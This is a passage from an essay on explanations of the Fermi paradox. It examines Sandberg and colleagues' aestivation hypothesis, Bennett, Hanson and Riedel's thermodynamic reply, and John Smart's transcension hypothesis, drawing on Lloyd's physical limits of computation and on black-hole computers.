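A civilization whose goal has no upper limit still has reason to expand even if it can multiply its resources by waiting, because the gains from waiting and expanding multiply. The aestivation paper estimates that a civilization expanding at 99 percent of the speed of light can reach about 70,000 times as much matter as one supercluster contains. This ratio is the same at any temperature, so a civilization that expands and then waits can do about 70,000 times as much computing as one that waits within a single supercluster.

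Expansion, unlike computing, is also urgent, because the accelerating universe carries more galaxies out of reach as time passes, and a rival may take the others. It therefore makes sense for a civilization to spread early and quickly, then stop. Its expansion would be brief by cosmic standards, which is one reason we might not have seen one in progress.

The hypothesis needs this early expansion. Sandberg and colleagues allow that some civilizations might sleep at home without ever spreading, but they would not answer the Fermi question because they would not stop a less patient civilization from building visible structures across the sky.

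### How patient a sleeper has to be

The gains from waiting accumulate very slowly. The number of bits a joule can erase grows at the universe's expansion rate, about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, or 7 percent over a billion years. A civilization that discounts the future at any higher constant rate should use its energy now. Bostrom's argument that even an impatient agent may launch distant probes does not apply here, because a sleeping civilization gives up the use of energy now for a benefit in a trillion years.

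Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons to expect extreme patience. A civilization that has reduced the dangers to its survival has less reason to discount the future. Impatient civilizations may never undertake projects that take millions of years, so the civilizations acting on the largest scales may all be patient. A civilization running on computers could also pause them and experience the wait as an instant. By the time it paused, it would have seen most of what the present universe has to offer, so it would miss little.

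Economic growth is another common reason for discounting, since money invested today will buy more later. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the upper limit of value?*, argue that this reason disappears over very long periods. A civilization can't acquire matter faster than the speed of light allows, so its economy can't keep growing exponentially. They add that their argument is less relevant to discounting for the risk that the future benefit never arrives.

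That risk is the main difficulty for a sleeper. Suppose the sleeper has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of losing its store of energy. After a billion years, the store could power 7 percent more computation, but the sleeper would have only a 37 percent chance of still having it. At a constant risk, which stopping the clocks does not reduce, the wait is worthwhile only if the store has a half-life of more than ten billion years.

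In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sandberg said that civilizations seem to have something like a half-life, and that the best protection is probably to have several copies, so that if one collapses, the others can resettle its space. Sandberg and colleagues also cite a proof that a system which slowly keeps adding backups has some chance of lasting forever. Although backups can restore a civilization's memory and rebuild its machines, they can't restore energy that has leaked away or that somebody else has used, so the sleepers also need guards.

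### Guarding territory during dormancy

A civilization that left nothing on guard while it slept might wake to find that latecomers had taken everything. Sandberg and colleagues therefore expect it to leave automatic systems running to stop anyone from reducing the value of its territory. These systems would watch for invaders, young civilizations, and members of their own civilization who tried to end the wait early. They might, for example, ban the launch of self-replicating probes for large-scale colonization.

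The guards address the non-exclusivity problem, the objection that a single civilization behaving differently would spoil the explanation. The authors accept that it is implausible for every civilization to choose sleep. But if one old civilization controls a large enough region and enforces the rule there, every civilization inside must stay quiet, whatever it wants. To us, it would look as if they had all independently chosen to sleep.

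The guards must be stronger than anyone they might have to stop. A young civilization deep inside the territory has supplies close at hand, while the guards have to bring theirs across interstellar distances. But the alarm spreads outwards at up to the speed of light, so help can come from a growing region. The outcome depends on how many resources it takes to move weapons. If it takes a great deal, "That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie" suggests, the guards may do better to overlook small newcomers or to make sure that none appear. Humanity exists, which rules out the second policy, at least here. If we live in a sleeper's territory, its guards tolerate young civilizations up to some level of technology.

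Borders with other mature civilizations may be easier to keep. Two such civilizations would have expanded at similar speeds and would have similar resources when they met. If each wants only resources, either can deter an invasion by threatening to destroy whatever it is about to lose. This threat would not deter a civilization that wants the resources destroyed, for example because it is devoted to reducing suffering and its neighbour plans to create a great deal of it. In the long run, cosmic expansion separates the parties, and Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that this seems to favour defence on the largest scales.

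Sandberg told Gizmodo that humanity could test for guards by launching large numbers of self-replicating probes to cover the reachable universe with its own infrastructure, though this may be unwise. If the sleepers were "halfway competent", their robots would come to stop the probes. If the probes spread widely and nothing happened, the idea that guards control our region would become very doubtful.

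### What the undisturbed galaxies rule out

A sleeper should also prevent the loss of its resources when that loss is large compared with the effort of preventing it. Sandberg and colleagues review the main ways galaxies lose useful matter and ask whether we would see anyone trying to stop these losses.

The most obvious loss is starlight. Over its lifetime, a star like the Sun radiates energy equivalent to about 0.07 percent of its mass. "That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie" treats this as too little to matter to a civilization that can later turn the rest of the star into energy. This helps the hypothesis, because covering or extinguishing stars on a large scale would be very visible.

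This step looks weak. 0.07 percent of the Sun's mass is more than two hundred times the mass of the Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson swarm, which would capture a third of the Sun's output, uses up only Mercury, which has about a twentieth of the Earth's mass. By their own standard, starlight seems well worth saving, unless storing energy on that scale is very hard. A commenter on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, similarly objected that fuel may go further in a colder universe, but the universe is losing its fuel in the meantime, so aestivating civilizations should gather hydrogen now, and we should see them doing it.

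Black holes take a larger share, about 2.5 percent of the matter that forms stars. A civilization may still be able to use that matter as energy but not as building material. To prevent this loss, it would have to stop very heavy stars from forming, perhaps by adding dust to gas clouds so that they break up into smaller pieces. We might then notice a shortage of hot blue stars. Gas also escapes from galaxies in winds, but a large galaxy probably loses less than 4 percent this way. "That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie" considers enclosing the Milky Way in a graphene balloon to keep the gas in, but rejects the idea because the balloon would weigh as much as 1.8 million suns and save only about ten times its own weight in gas.

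Collisions between galaxies are more informative, because they can throw large amounts of matter into intergalactic space. To steer a galaxy out of the way, a civilization has to throw some of the galaxy's mass in the other direction. Most of that mass is dark matter, which may not work as fuel. Moving the whole galaxy using only ordinary matter would use up practically all of it, so a civilization that wants ordinary matter should let the collision happen. But if it values dark matter as a source of energy, the manoeuvre could be worthwhile. A manoeuvre spread over a billion years would shine as brightly as 500 trillion suns, and astronomers have seen nothing like it. They also haven't seen any civilization pulling distant galaxies together before cosmic expansion separates them.

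The undisturbed galaxies are therefore evidence against sleepers that want as much mass-energy as possible, dark matter included, and against sleepers that want as much as possible in one connected region. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleepers near us either have no interest in anything beyond their own galaxy or supercluster, or want to spread everywhere and don't care whether the parts stay connected. According to the notes on a 2018 80,000 Hours interview with Sandberg, the unmoved galaxies make it more likely that such a civilization has local outposts throughout the universe, which we would not notice until we broke their rules.

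This considerably narrows the range of goals that give a civilization a reason to move galaxies. A civilization that wants a single, shared body of knowledge has such a reason, because it loses a great deal when its regions can no longer communicate. But if it wants to produce happy minds, it can let its regions drift apart, since the minds can be just as happy without contact between regions.

### Spending order instead of energy

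Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that aestivating civilizations have no reason to wait. They object that the hypothesis treats energy as the scarce resource, when a computer needs negentropy to erase bits.

Negentropy is how far a system is from its greatest possible disorder. The sea contains an enormous amount of heat, but a ship can't run on it if everything around is equally warm. A hot stone in cold water can drive an engine until the two reach the same temperature. Apart from the work the engine has done, all the energy is still there, but it can no longer drive the engine. Measured in bits, negentropy is the number of bits that a system can erase. Bennett and colleagues stress that one bit of negentropy always erases one bit of error, however warm or cold the background is.

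To see where the original argument goes wrong, they build a model in which it works. A memory tape fills up with random bits. A machine erases them using energy from a reservoir, and passes their disorder to a background so large that nothing the machine does can change its temperature, *T*. The reservoir can supply a great deal of work but can't absorb any disorder, so all the disorder must go into the background, which takes *kT* ln 2 of energy per bit. Waiting for a lower *T* therefore reduces the energy needed to erase each bit, exactly as Sandberg and colleagues claim.

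Real matter is not like that reservoir, because it can absorb disorder. Take two equal blocks, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, each with heat capacity *C*, the heat needed to warm it by one degree. An engine running between them can power the erasing machine, which passes the disorder of the erased bits into the colder block. The process ends when both blocks are at 250 kelvin. Their combined entropy has then risen by

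*C* ln(250/400) + *C* ln(250/100) ≈ 0.45 *C*

which is enough to absorb about 0.64 *C*/*k* erased bits. The temperature of the background appears nowhere in this calculation, so the result is the same today as in a trillion years. If the blocks had simply touched, they would also have ended up at 250 kelvin, but without erasing anything.

The universe is full of such differences. Stars are hot and the dust around them is cold, and hydrogen can still fuse into heavier elements. Sandberg and colleagues mentioned that a civilization could use ordered systems instead of energy to erase information, but they thought that making such a system would take work unless somebody found one untapped. Bennett and colleagues answer that the present universe is full of untapped ones. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares negentropy to savings that can be withdrawn at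 any time without penalty.

Cooling a computer uses negentropy, but an ideal refrigerator lets its owner recover that negentropy when the computer warms up again. Since cold computers make fewer errors, there is a reason to refrigerate them, but this doesn't require waiting for the universe to cool.

### The greedy and the patient

Bennett and colleagues do find a situation in which waiting helps. Suppose all of a civilization's matter has reached the same temperature, so it can no longer get work from differences within that matter. It can still run an engine between the matter and the colder background, and the engine can extract more work as the background cools.

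Let the reservoir have constant heat capacity *C* and temperature *T*_R, and let the background be at *T*. When a perfect engine takes a small amount of heat d*Q* from the reservoir, it has to pass d*Q* × *T*/*T*_R on to the background to keep total entropy from falling. It can turn the rest into work:

d*W* = d*Q* (1 − *T*/*T*_R)

As the reservoir cools by a small amount d*T*_R, it gives up heat *C* d*T*_R. Adding up the work from the reservoir's starting temperature down to *T* gives

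*W* = *CT* (*x* − 1 − ln *x*)

where *x* is the reservoir's starting temperature divided by the temperature of the background. Each erasure costs *kT* ln 2, so the number of erasures is

*N* = (*C*/(*k* ln 2)) (*x* − 1 − ln *x*)

For large *x*, this is nearly proportional to *x*, so a background a thousand times colder allows about a thousand times as many erasures. If the reservoir is warmer than the background by only a small fraction *d*, the bracket is tiny, about *d*²/2.

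A greedy civilization uses each temperature difference as soon as it appears, while a patient one sleeps until the background is as cold as it will get. The table compares the two, in units of *C*/(*k* ln 2), for a reservoir that starts out 100 times as warm as the background. The background then cools by a factor of 1,000.

| Strategy | Erasures |
|---|---|
| Use the difference now, then every new difference at once | 94.4 |
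| Use the difference now, then act whenever the reservoir is 10 percent warmer than the background | 94.7 |
| Use the difference now, then sleep until the end | 1,086 |
| Sleep from the start | 99,987 |

After its first round, the greedy civilization gets almost nothing from the cooling of the universe. If it acts twice as often, each temperature difference is half as large and yields a quarter as much work, so its total from the later rounds halves. In the limit of continuous action, the total is zero, because the reservoir cools along with the background and loses its heat at temperatures too close to the background's to do any work.

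This supports the original argument, but only for a civilization whose matter has already reached a single temperature. Until then, it can use the temperature differences within its matter without reducing the later gain, because the energy remains in lukewarm matter and can still be used when the background is colder. Most of its computing might therefore still take place in the far future, as Sandberg and colleagues suppose, but the civilization has no reason to be idle in the meantime.

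This is true only if the disorder goes into matter that the civilization controls. A civilization that lets heat escape into the open sky today gives up part of the later bonus. Bennett and colleagues therefore argue that a civilization has reason to put off its erasures only once it controls all accessible matter closely enough to prevent wasteful processes and has used up all the order within that matter. Every shining star is such a wasteful process, and the present universe is very far from meeting either condition.

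### Why a cooling universe makes matter more valuable

Bennett and colleagues go further and argue that even a civilization whose own matter is all lukewarm does not need to sleep yet. It can build a large, well-insulated container that is empty except for radiation at the temperature of the background, then run an engine between its warmer matter and this colder radiation. The disorder goes into the trapped radiation, where the civilization can still access it, rather than into open space. An ideal version of the process is reversible, so the civilization loses none of the later bonus. It can keep building containers as long as it can find matter for the walls.

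Inert matter with no internal differences would have no thermodynamic value if the universe stayed at one temperature, but in a cooling universe it can serve as a wall and a store of heat. A lump of rock at 2.7 kelvin is worthless as fuel today because *x* is 1 and the formula gives zero. When the background has cooled to a millionth of its present temperature, *x* for the same rock, if well insulated, is a million. Real materials hold less heat as they approach absolute zero, so the formula overestimates the rock's value. This cooling is therefore another reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter that nobody could use now.

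Bennett and colleagues extend the argument beyond computing to projects that consist of moving things. A civilization that wanted to arrange matter into galaxy-sized works of art, for example, would lose energy to friction, so the same reasoning would apply to it. This makes the incentive to gather matter broader than it was in the original hypothesis.

They also find a different reason to work slowly. Each step of a computation run at a finite speed wastes some negentropy, but less if the step takes longer. A civilization that wants to work slowly should therefore start as soon as possible. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that defence will probably require a good deal of activity anyway, since somebody has to watch for attacks and be ready to respond.

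### How much of the hypothesis survives

The reply's central point is ordinary thermodynamics and seems correct. A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that no real process is perfectly reversible, because some heat always leaks away, so early erasures must reduce what can be done later. This is true of any actual machine, but a sleeping civilization also loses negentropy without erasing anything, as its stars burn and its hot and cold matter mix. The same commenter noted that the civilization would have to stop this decay before sleeping. Stopping it would mean interfering with stars on a large scale, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that aestivation be invisible.

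Another possible loophole is that some very cold places already exist. The horizon of a black hole with a billion times the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin. Sandberg and colleagues mention that such black holes are much colder than the background and will stay so for about 520 billion years. If a civilization could discard heat into one, it would already have a gain of more than 10¹⁶ over the present background. So even if erasing a bit always meant discarding heat, waiting for the background to cool might not be the best available strategy.

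Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the background radiation as an infinite heat sink at a given temperature, although the real radiation also becomes thinner as the universe expands. This could invalidate both the original argument and the reply. Heat would take longer and longer to escape, no insulation is perfect, and atoms have a finite size. It is therefore unclear whether even a civilization that has met both conditions would benefit from waiting.

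Sandberg confirmed to them that their summary of the argument was fair. The original authors also helped build the model by email, though they did not endorse it, and they do not seem to have published a reply. In the later 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg was still considering the idea of sleeping through the present era, and wondered whether people could make a contract to be woken "in a billion or a trillion years", when the universe suits them better.

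### With the physics and without it

If Sandberg and colleagues are right about the physics, the sleepers stay quiet because of temperature, which affects every agent whose goals depend on computing. The hypothesis still assumes something about what civilizations want, since they must be extraordinarily patient and the undisturbed galaxies rule out some of the most ambitious goals. But it does not require them to be content with little. They seek all the resources they can reach and leave sentries to guard what they have gathered. This behavior fits Thorstad's unlimited pursuit claim, the strongest version of instrumental convergence. It casts doubt only on the assumption that an agent that wants resources will use them soon after getting them.

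The hypothesis is also better than most at making predictions that its rivals do not. It predicts that sleeping civilizations would leave guards to stop our probes and would protect the Galaxy's gas from black holes and winds. In an empty Galaxy, nobody would do either. So far, the evidence has ruled out only some kinds of sleeping civilization, and an invisible one that wastes nothing worth saving would still look the same as an empty Galaxy.

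If Bennett and colleagues are right instead, no agent has a physical reason to stay dormant while there are still stars to use. A civilization that sleeps anyway must value quiet for its own sake or have a strategic reason unrelated to temperature. One such civilization could still impose silence on its neighbours, but we would then be explaining the silent sky by the preferences of whichever civilization arrived first. The convergent reasons to gather matter would be as strong as before, and the cooling of the universe would add to them. Ordinary starlight would also be better evidence that no expanding civilization has reached our part of the universe, because each star is using up order that such a civilization could use today without reducing what it could do later.

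## The transcension hypothesis of a move into ever denser matter

A civilization that sleeps until the universe cools still wants all the matter it can reach. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilization instead loses interest in distant matter, because it gains more by packing what it has into smaller and denser machines. It moves into what he calls "inner space" and ends up in something like a black hole. Such a civilization would fade from distant observers' view soon after inventing radio.

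Explanations of this kind predate Fermi's question. Ćirković traces them to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who suggested in 1933 that older civilizations had evolved into a "superreason" with nearly godlike powers and interests we can't imagine. Smart's version is more specific about where civilizations go and why.

Smart makes two claims that need separate arguments. The first is that all civilizations are bound to move into ever denser matter, much as embryos are bound to grow into adults. The second is that density is the best means to computing and learning. This second claim is a claim of instrumental convergence, since computing and learning help with most goals, but the convergent resource is compactness instead of a large quantity of matter. It could be true even if civilizations are not bound to develop in any particular way.

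### An embryo as a model of the universe

In *Evo Devo Universe?*, a chapter of the NASA book *Cosmos and Culture*, Smart (2009) divides processes throughout the universe into "development", which reliably reaches the same result, and "evolution", which experiments and diverges. Identical twins, for example, have the same organs in the same places because of development, but different fingerprints because of evolution in this sense. By Smart's rule of thumb, about 95 percent of what happens is unpredictable, but a few processes should turn out the same way everywhere. He proposes that the growth of intelligence is one of them.

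An embryo develops reliably because its genes come from a long line of ancestors that managed to reproduce. Smart draws a parallel with some cosmologists' suggestion that universes also reproduce, through black holes. If intelligent life gathers knowledge and carries it into a black hole, it might help the next universe develop. Civilizations would then transcend for much the same reason that embryos develop reliably, because their universe comes from a line of universes in which this worked.

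Nobody has observed another universe, and Smart calls the framework a "speculative philosophy", distinct from the established biology that inspired it. It also isn't obvious why a reproducing universe would need civilizations, since stars make many black holes without them. Smart would have to answer that the knowledge civilizations pass on matters, not the number of black holes. This further assumes that information can survive the passage from one universe to the next.

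As evidence closer to home, Smart argues that the most complex things in the universe have appeared in ever smaller regions and have used space, time, energy and matter ever more efficiently. His main example is the human brain, which fits about 100 trillion connections into a small, mobile package. Each kind of computing machinery improves until it reaches its limits, and then a denser kind replaces it. The last kind made of ordinary matter may be only hundreds of years away, and Smart thinks black holes are the only denser kind left after that.

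Smart also expects the move to be one-way. He suggests that you might try becoming a sea of single-celled organisms once if you could return, but you wouldn't stay. This is plausible about minds, but it doesn't rule out expansion, because being unwilling to become simpler is no reason to refuse a second star system.

### Why anyone would want to live in a black hole

Smart lists several attractions besides computing, including a kind of time travel into the future. Clocks near a black hole run slowly as seen from far away, so an observer near the black hole sees the rest of the universe sped up. Smart imagines a civilization that has turned all its local matter into the best possible computer and finds the universe outside increasingly repetitive. It could watch the rest of cosmic history from the edge of a black hole in almost no time by its own clocks, and collect whatever was still worth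 knowing.

An observer who hovers just above a black hole's horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return, sees the outside speeded up, but hovering there takes enormous thrust. An observer who falls freely into a non-rotating black hole sees only a limited stretch of outside history before reaching the centre. Smart accepts that entry is irreversible and calls the result "a jail of its own choosing". He also admits that the inhabitants would need to keep their structure intact during the fall, and speculates that they might be built from parts smaller than atoms.

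Another attraction of black holes is the chance to meet other civilizations. The Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours should collapse into a single galaxy in 50 to 100 billion years, though the wait would seem short to civilizations inside black holes. Smart expects these civilizations to meet there, compare what they have learned, and compete in a form of natural selection before their black holes give rise to new universes.

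Galaxy mergers do not guarantee such meetings, because stars are so far apart that most pass one another without touching, and a black hole with the mass of a planet would be a much smaller target than a star. Smart also considers a more active version, in which civilizations travel to the giant black hole at the centre of their galaxy. He counts this as transcension because they settle nothing on the way. But a civilization that can send an object of planetary mass across the Galaxy can also send a 30-gram probe.

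### The ethical case against probes and messages

Smart needs to explain why no civilization sends out probes or messages before it transcends. He argues that one-way messages make the civilizations that receive them more alike. Civilizations that later merge can learn from one another only to the extent that they differ, so broadcasting reduces what they can learn by merging. Smart therefore expects every advanced civilization to discover and obey a "No-Broadcasting Directive". In the 2012 paper, he connects this with the zoo hypothesis, the idea that older civilizations deliberately leave younger ones alone.

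He predicts that someone will one day use information theory to prove that one-way messages always reduce variety. This seems doubtful as a general claim, because receivers can combine the same message with different prior knowledge, just as readers in different countries have interpreted the same books differently. More importantly, the argument is about contact. A machine that gathers hydrogen in an uninhabited system and sends no messages doesn't make civilizations more alike. Even if the directive were binding, it would leave most of the Galaxy open to discreet expansion.

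The directive also depends on advanced minds being good. In a 2021 essay for Centauri Dreams, Smart says he strongly believes that networks of people and machines become more ethical the longer they survive, and that machine intelligence will restrain itself better than biological life could. He adds that "there is little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs". Bostrom's orthogonality thesis counts against Smart's view, because it holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

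The same essay describes the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev, who began using a radio telescope in Ukraine in 1999 to send greetings to nearby stars. Zaitsev asked nobody's permission and consulted few people. He shared Smart's optimism, thinking that anyone able to receive the messages would be more ethical than we are, but he drew the opposite practical conclusion from it.

### Embryos that fail and civilizations that refuse

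Smart allows that some civilizations may resist transcension and stay in ordinary space. He calls these "developmental failures" and expects them to be very rare, because living things rarely fail late in development. Evo Devo Universe, a research community Smart co-founded with the philosopher Clément Vidal, offers miscarriage as the classic example. The rate falls from 40 percent in the first week of pregnancy to 0.1 percent in week 42, as increasingly complex networks stabilize the fetus.

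A reader of the 2021 essay objected that this may be survivorship bias, because embryos with serious defects die early and leave the healthy ones behind. For example, suppose 400 of 1,000 embryos have a defect that kills them in the first week, while the other 600 face a constant risk of 0.1 percent a week. The weekly death rate then falls from 40 percent to 0.1 percent, although no embryo has become more stable.

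Smart replied that early deaths and growing stability both play a part. He isn't sure which matters more, though his intuition favours the stability of the mature organism. The same reader argued that adults become predictable because their culture shapes them, and that people in different cultures turn out very differently. Smart answered that culture adds variety to a common plan. He pointed out that old people without children or close social ties still settle into routines, though they might be expected to become wilder if social pressure were what made adults predictable.

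These answers are reasonable for organisms, but a civilization differs from an embryo mainly in what happens after it fails. A failed embryo dies and leaves nothing behind, while a civilization that fails to transcend still exists, with a galaxy of unused matter around it. Cancer might be a better biological comparison, since a few cells escape the controls of development and then spread.

Smart's own estimates make the difficulty worse. He puts the number of civilizations in our group of galaxies at between two and two million, and leans towards the high end. If holdouts were as rare as miscarriages in week 42, or one in a thousand, two million civilizations would still include 2,000 of them. Because of the non-exclusivity problem, the hypothesis can't explain the Fermi paradox if even one of them spreads.

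Smart allows for some lapses by young civilizations, and expects brief broadcasts or subtle engineering in small parts of a few galaxies. But self-replicating probes would not stop when their makers transcended. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, a civilization could build the power supply for an intergalactic launch in a few decades, well within the centuries that Smart allows before the final stage. The hypothesis therefore requires nearly every civilization to refrain from launching such probes before it matures, when Smart expects civilizations to show the least restraint.

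Ćirković is more cautious and thinks nobody can yet estimate how closely such transformations would be correlated, because their nature is still unknown. If the laws of physics make density advantageous enough, the transformations might be closely correlated without any cosmic plan.

### What compression does for a computer

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), worked out how powerful a computer could be if the laws of physics were the only obstacle. To flip a bit, a physical system has to move from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics sets a least time for this:

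Δ*t* = π*ħ*/(2*E*)

Here *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, and *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Twice the energy allows a flip in half the time. If a designer divides the same energy among a thousand components, each works a thousand times more slowly, so the total does not change:

operations per second ≤ 2*E*/(π*ħ*)

A kilogram of matter contains 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules by *E* = *mc*². If all of that energy went into computing, the kilogram could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and ten kilograms could perform ten times as many. This limit doesn't depend on the computer's size, so squeezing a kilogram into a smaller space doesn't increase the number of operations it could perform per second.

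Size does affect memory. The number of bits a system can hold is its greatest possible entropy divided by Boltzmann's constant and by ln 2. For a kilogram in a one-litre box, Lloyd estimates this at 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. For a black hole, the entropy is proportional to the area of the horizon, and the horizon's radius is proportional to the mass *m*, so memory grows with the square of the mass:

bits = 4π*m*²/(*m*_P² ln 2)

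where *m*_P is the Planck mass, 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms. The table compares four computers. Lloyd calculated the values for one kilogram, and the values for ten follow from the same formulas.

| Computer | Operations per second | Memory in bits | Bit flips while a signal crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg in one litre | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.1 × 10³¹ | about 10¹⁰ |
| 1 kg black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | about 0.2 |
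| 10 kg in ten litres | 5.4 × 10⁵¹ | 2.1 × 10³² | about 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 kg black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵¹ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | about 0.2 |

The last column shows the benefit of compression. In the one-litre computer, each bit can flip about ten billion times before a signal crosses it, so distant parts must work independently for long stretches. In a black hole, a signal gets round the horizon before an average bit has flipped once. This property impressed Smart because communication and computation become a single process.

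The best density for computing depends on the goal. Higher density helps with a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. But Lloyd finds that a larger computer is better for work that divides into independent parts or needs a lot of memory, and compressing a one-kilogram computer from a litre to a black hole leaves it with only about one part in 560 trillion of its memory. A civilization made up of many minds, each living mostly its own life, has divisible work.

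### A black hole gains more from extra mass

Compression also doesn't make extra matter useless. In *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Vidal is sympathetic to the idea that intelligence heads for black holes, but quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's observation that once a computer is as efficient as possible, only more mass can make it more powerful. Smart's civilization reaches the limit of efficiency before it enters a black hole. At that limit, it has no other way to improve, so another kilogram should matter more to it than to us.

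Black holes strengthen the case for gathering mass. A black hole with ten times the mass can perform ten times as many operations per second and has a hundred times as much memory. It also lasts a thousand times as long, because black holes evaporate by giving off radiation, and heavier ones evaporate more slowly. Lloyd puts the lifetime of a one-kilogram black hole at about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, long enough for about 10³² operations. Because speed and lifespan both grow with mass, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) conclude in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that the total number of operations over a black hole's life grows with the fourth power of its mass. By their formula, a black hole needs a mass of about 70,000 tonnes to last a year.

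A black hole's memory per kilogram also increases with its mass. A black hole of about 6 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, the mass of an asteroid several kilometres across, holds as many bits per kilogram as Lloyd's one-litre computer, and heavier black holes hold more per kilogram. If two equal black holes merge without losing mass, their combined memory doubles. Smart's competing civilizations would then have a reason to collect as much matter as they could before the merger.

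The drawback of a larger black hole is that each bit flips more slowly. In a black hole with the mass of the Sun, an average bit flips about 7,000 times a second, which is slower than in an ordinary computer chip. A civilization that cared about speed would prefer smaller black holes, but it could still use more matter to make more of them.

*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* proposes a stricter limit, under which a one-kilogram black hole can perform only about 10⁴⁷ operations per second and the number grows with the mass to the power 3/7. A single black hole with ten times the mass would perform only 2.7 times as many operations, while ten separate one-kilogram black holes would perform ten times as many. Under this limit, a civilization would still have reason to want more matter, but it would get more computation by dividing that matter among separate black holes.

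A possible exception is the hypercomputer, a hypothetical machine that solves problems no ordinary computer could solve in any finite time. *Black Holes* (2011), an earlier paper by Vidal, mentions that slowly rotating black holes might allow one. If a civilization could get unlimited computing from a single black hole, more mass might be pointless. But in the best-known scheme, the computer runs forever outside the black hole while the person who wants the answer falls in. The computer would need unlimited memory, and energy to correct its errors, so somebody would still have to gather resources.

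### Whether anyone could use such a computer

Lloyd warned that a black-hole computer might be impossible to build. Its users would have to encode a problem in the matter that forms the black hole, let the black hole process it, and read the answer from the radiation that comes out. This requires information to escape in altered form, but Smart's 2009 account assumes that no information escapes. Inhabitants who did not want to report to anyone outside would not need the radiation, but they would need some way to live and calculate inside the black hole.

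Reilly and Lloyd are more pessimistic about errors. Each error adds disorder that the computer has to store or expel. The number of operations a black hole can perform grows with the fourth power of its mass, but its storage grows only with the square. The tolerable share of errors therefore shrinks as the mass grows, from roughly one in 2 × 10¹⁵ operations for a one-kilogram black hole to one in 10⁷⁶ for one with the mass of the Sun. Reilly and Lloyd say the problem appears "physically intractable" even for very small black holes. Black holes also scramble information so thoroughly that decoding the answer may be like breaking a very good cipher.

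Density makes cooling difficult well before this point, because a compact computer has little surface through which to shed heat. Lloyd calculates that his one-litre computer would overheat if it made more than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output. He suggests running the computer more slowly.

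A civilization might therefore stop at a less extreme design. Lloyd describes a computer made of ordinary matter that stores about one bit on each atomic nucleus and performs about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram. This computer is very dense by our standards, but its power still increases in direct proportion to its mass. If black holes are unusable, the trend towards density therefore ends with a machine that can be improved by adding more matter.

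Human experience does not suggest that density replaces quantity either. Lloyd notes that the space a bit takes up shrank from about a square centimetre to a square micrometre in fifty years. People responded by making far more computers. Reilly and Lloyd point out that training a large language model now takes megawatts of power, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. So far, total demand has grown as computing has become cheaper and denser.

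### Whether distance makes more matter worthless

Smart could reply that matter light-years away is no use to a civilization that thinks very fast. A signal takes about eight and a half years to reach the nearest star and return, and in that time a one-kilogram computer at Lloyd's limit could perform more than 10⁵⁹ operations. A mind that thought at anything like this speed might consider a colony there too remote to be part of the same civilization.

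This is the best physical argument for staying home. It counts against spreading a single mind over many stars, but not against bringing the matter back or letting distant computers do work that rarely needs an answer from home. A very fast thinker might be too impatient for either, since a delay of decades would feel immensely long to it. But impatience depends on an agent's values, and Smart's civilizations are supposed to wait tens of billions of years for a merger. If they can make that wait feel short by slowing their own clocks near a black hole, they can do the same while probes fetch more matter.

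So the limits on computing constrain agents with almost any goal, but they don't make staying home the best policy for most of them. The decision to stay must come from another motive, which in Smart's account is mainly a love of learning. His civilizations have nothing new left to learn from the universe, and they value one another's differences too much to interfere. An agent that only wanted to learn might well reach this point, but one that wanted more happy minds or more digits of pi would still have a use for every star.

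The civilizations still seek resources, at least at first. They convert all the matter around them into computers before they go further, so they could be evidence only against Thorstad's unlimited pursuit claim. Smart's developmental law, unlike the physics of computing, would make civilizations with many different goals stop at the same place.

### Signals that stop and planets that go missing

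Smart deserves credit for proposing tests. The 2012 paper predicts that the weak radio, radar and television signals leaking from young civilizations should always cease as machine intelligence takes over. Later, the signs of life in the atmospheres of these civilizations' planets should also disappear from astronomers' view. Civilizations probably arose earlier in the inner part of the Galaxy's habitable region, so Smart expects an inner ring, the "galactic transcension zone", where planets with signs of life are much rarer than farther out. The 2009 chapter adds that very compact objects might be travelling towards the galactic centre, and that astronomers could detect them if their gravity bends the light of stars behind them.

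Nobody seems to have carried out any of these tests. Astronomers can't watch alien signals stop because they haven't found any. Even if transcension were common, they would need a lot of luck to see a signal stop. Suppose a million civilizations had arisen in the Milky Way at an even rate over the past five billion years, and each leaked signals for 300 years. On average, 0.06 of them would be leaking signals at any given time.

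A signal that stopped would also be weak evidence for transcension, because its senders might have destroyed themselves or switched to cables and narrow beams. An inner ring with few living planets would be weak evidence too, since exploding stars are more frequent where stars are crowded and might have sterilized the planets there. Such findings would favour Smart's account over the view that the Galaxy is empty, or that long-lived civilizations keep broadcasting, but not over many of its other rivals.

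A planet that became a black hole would leave a more distinctive trace. An Earth-mass black hole would be less than two centimetres across, but it would pull on its star exactly as the planet had. Astronomers might find a star that wobbles as if an Earth were orbiting it, although no planet is seen passing in front of it. They would have to rule out an ordinary planet on a slightly tilted orbit, and such a weak wobble is very hard to measure. But few other explanations of the silence predict an object with a planet's mass but not its size.

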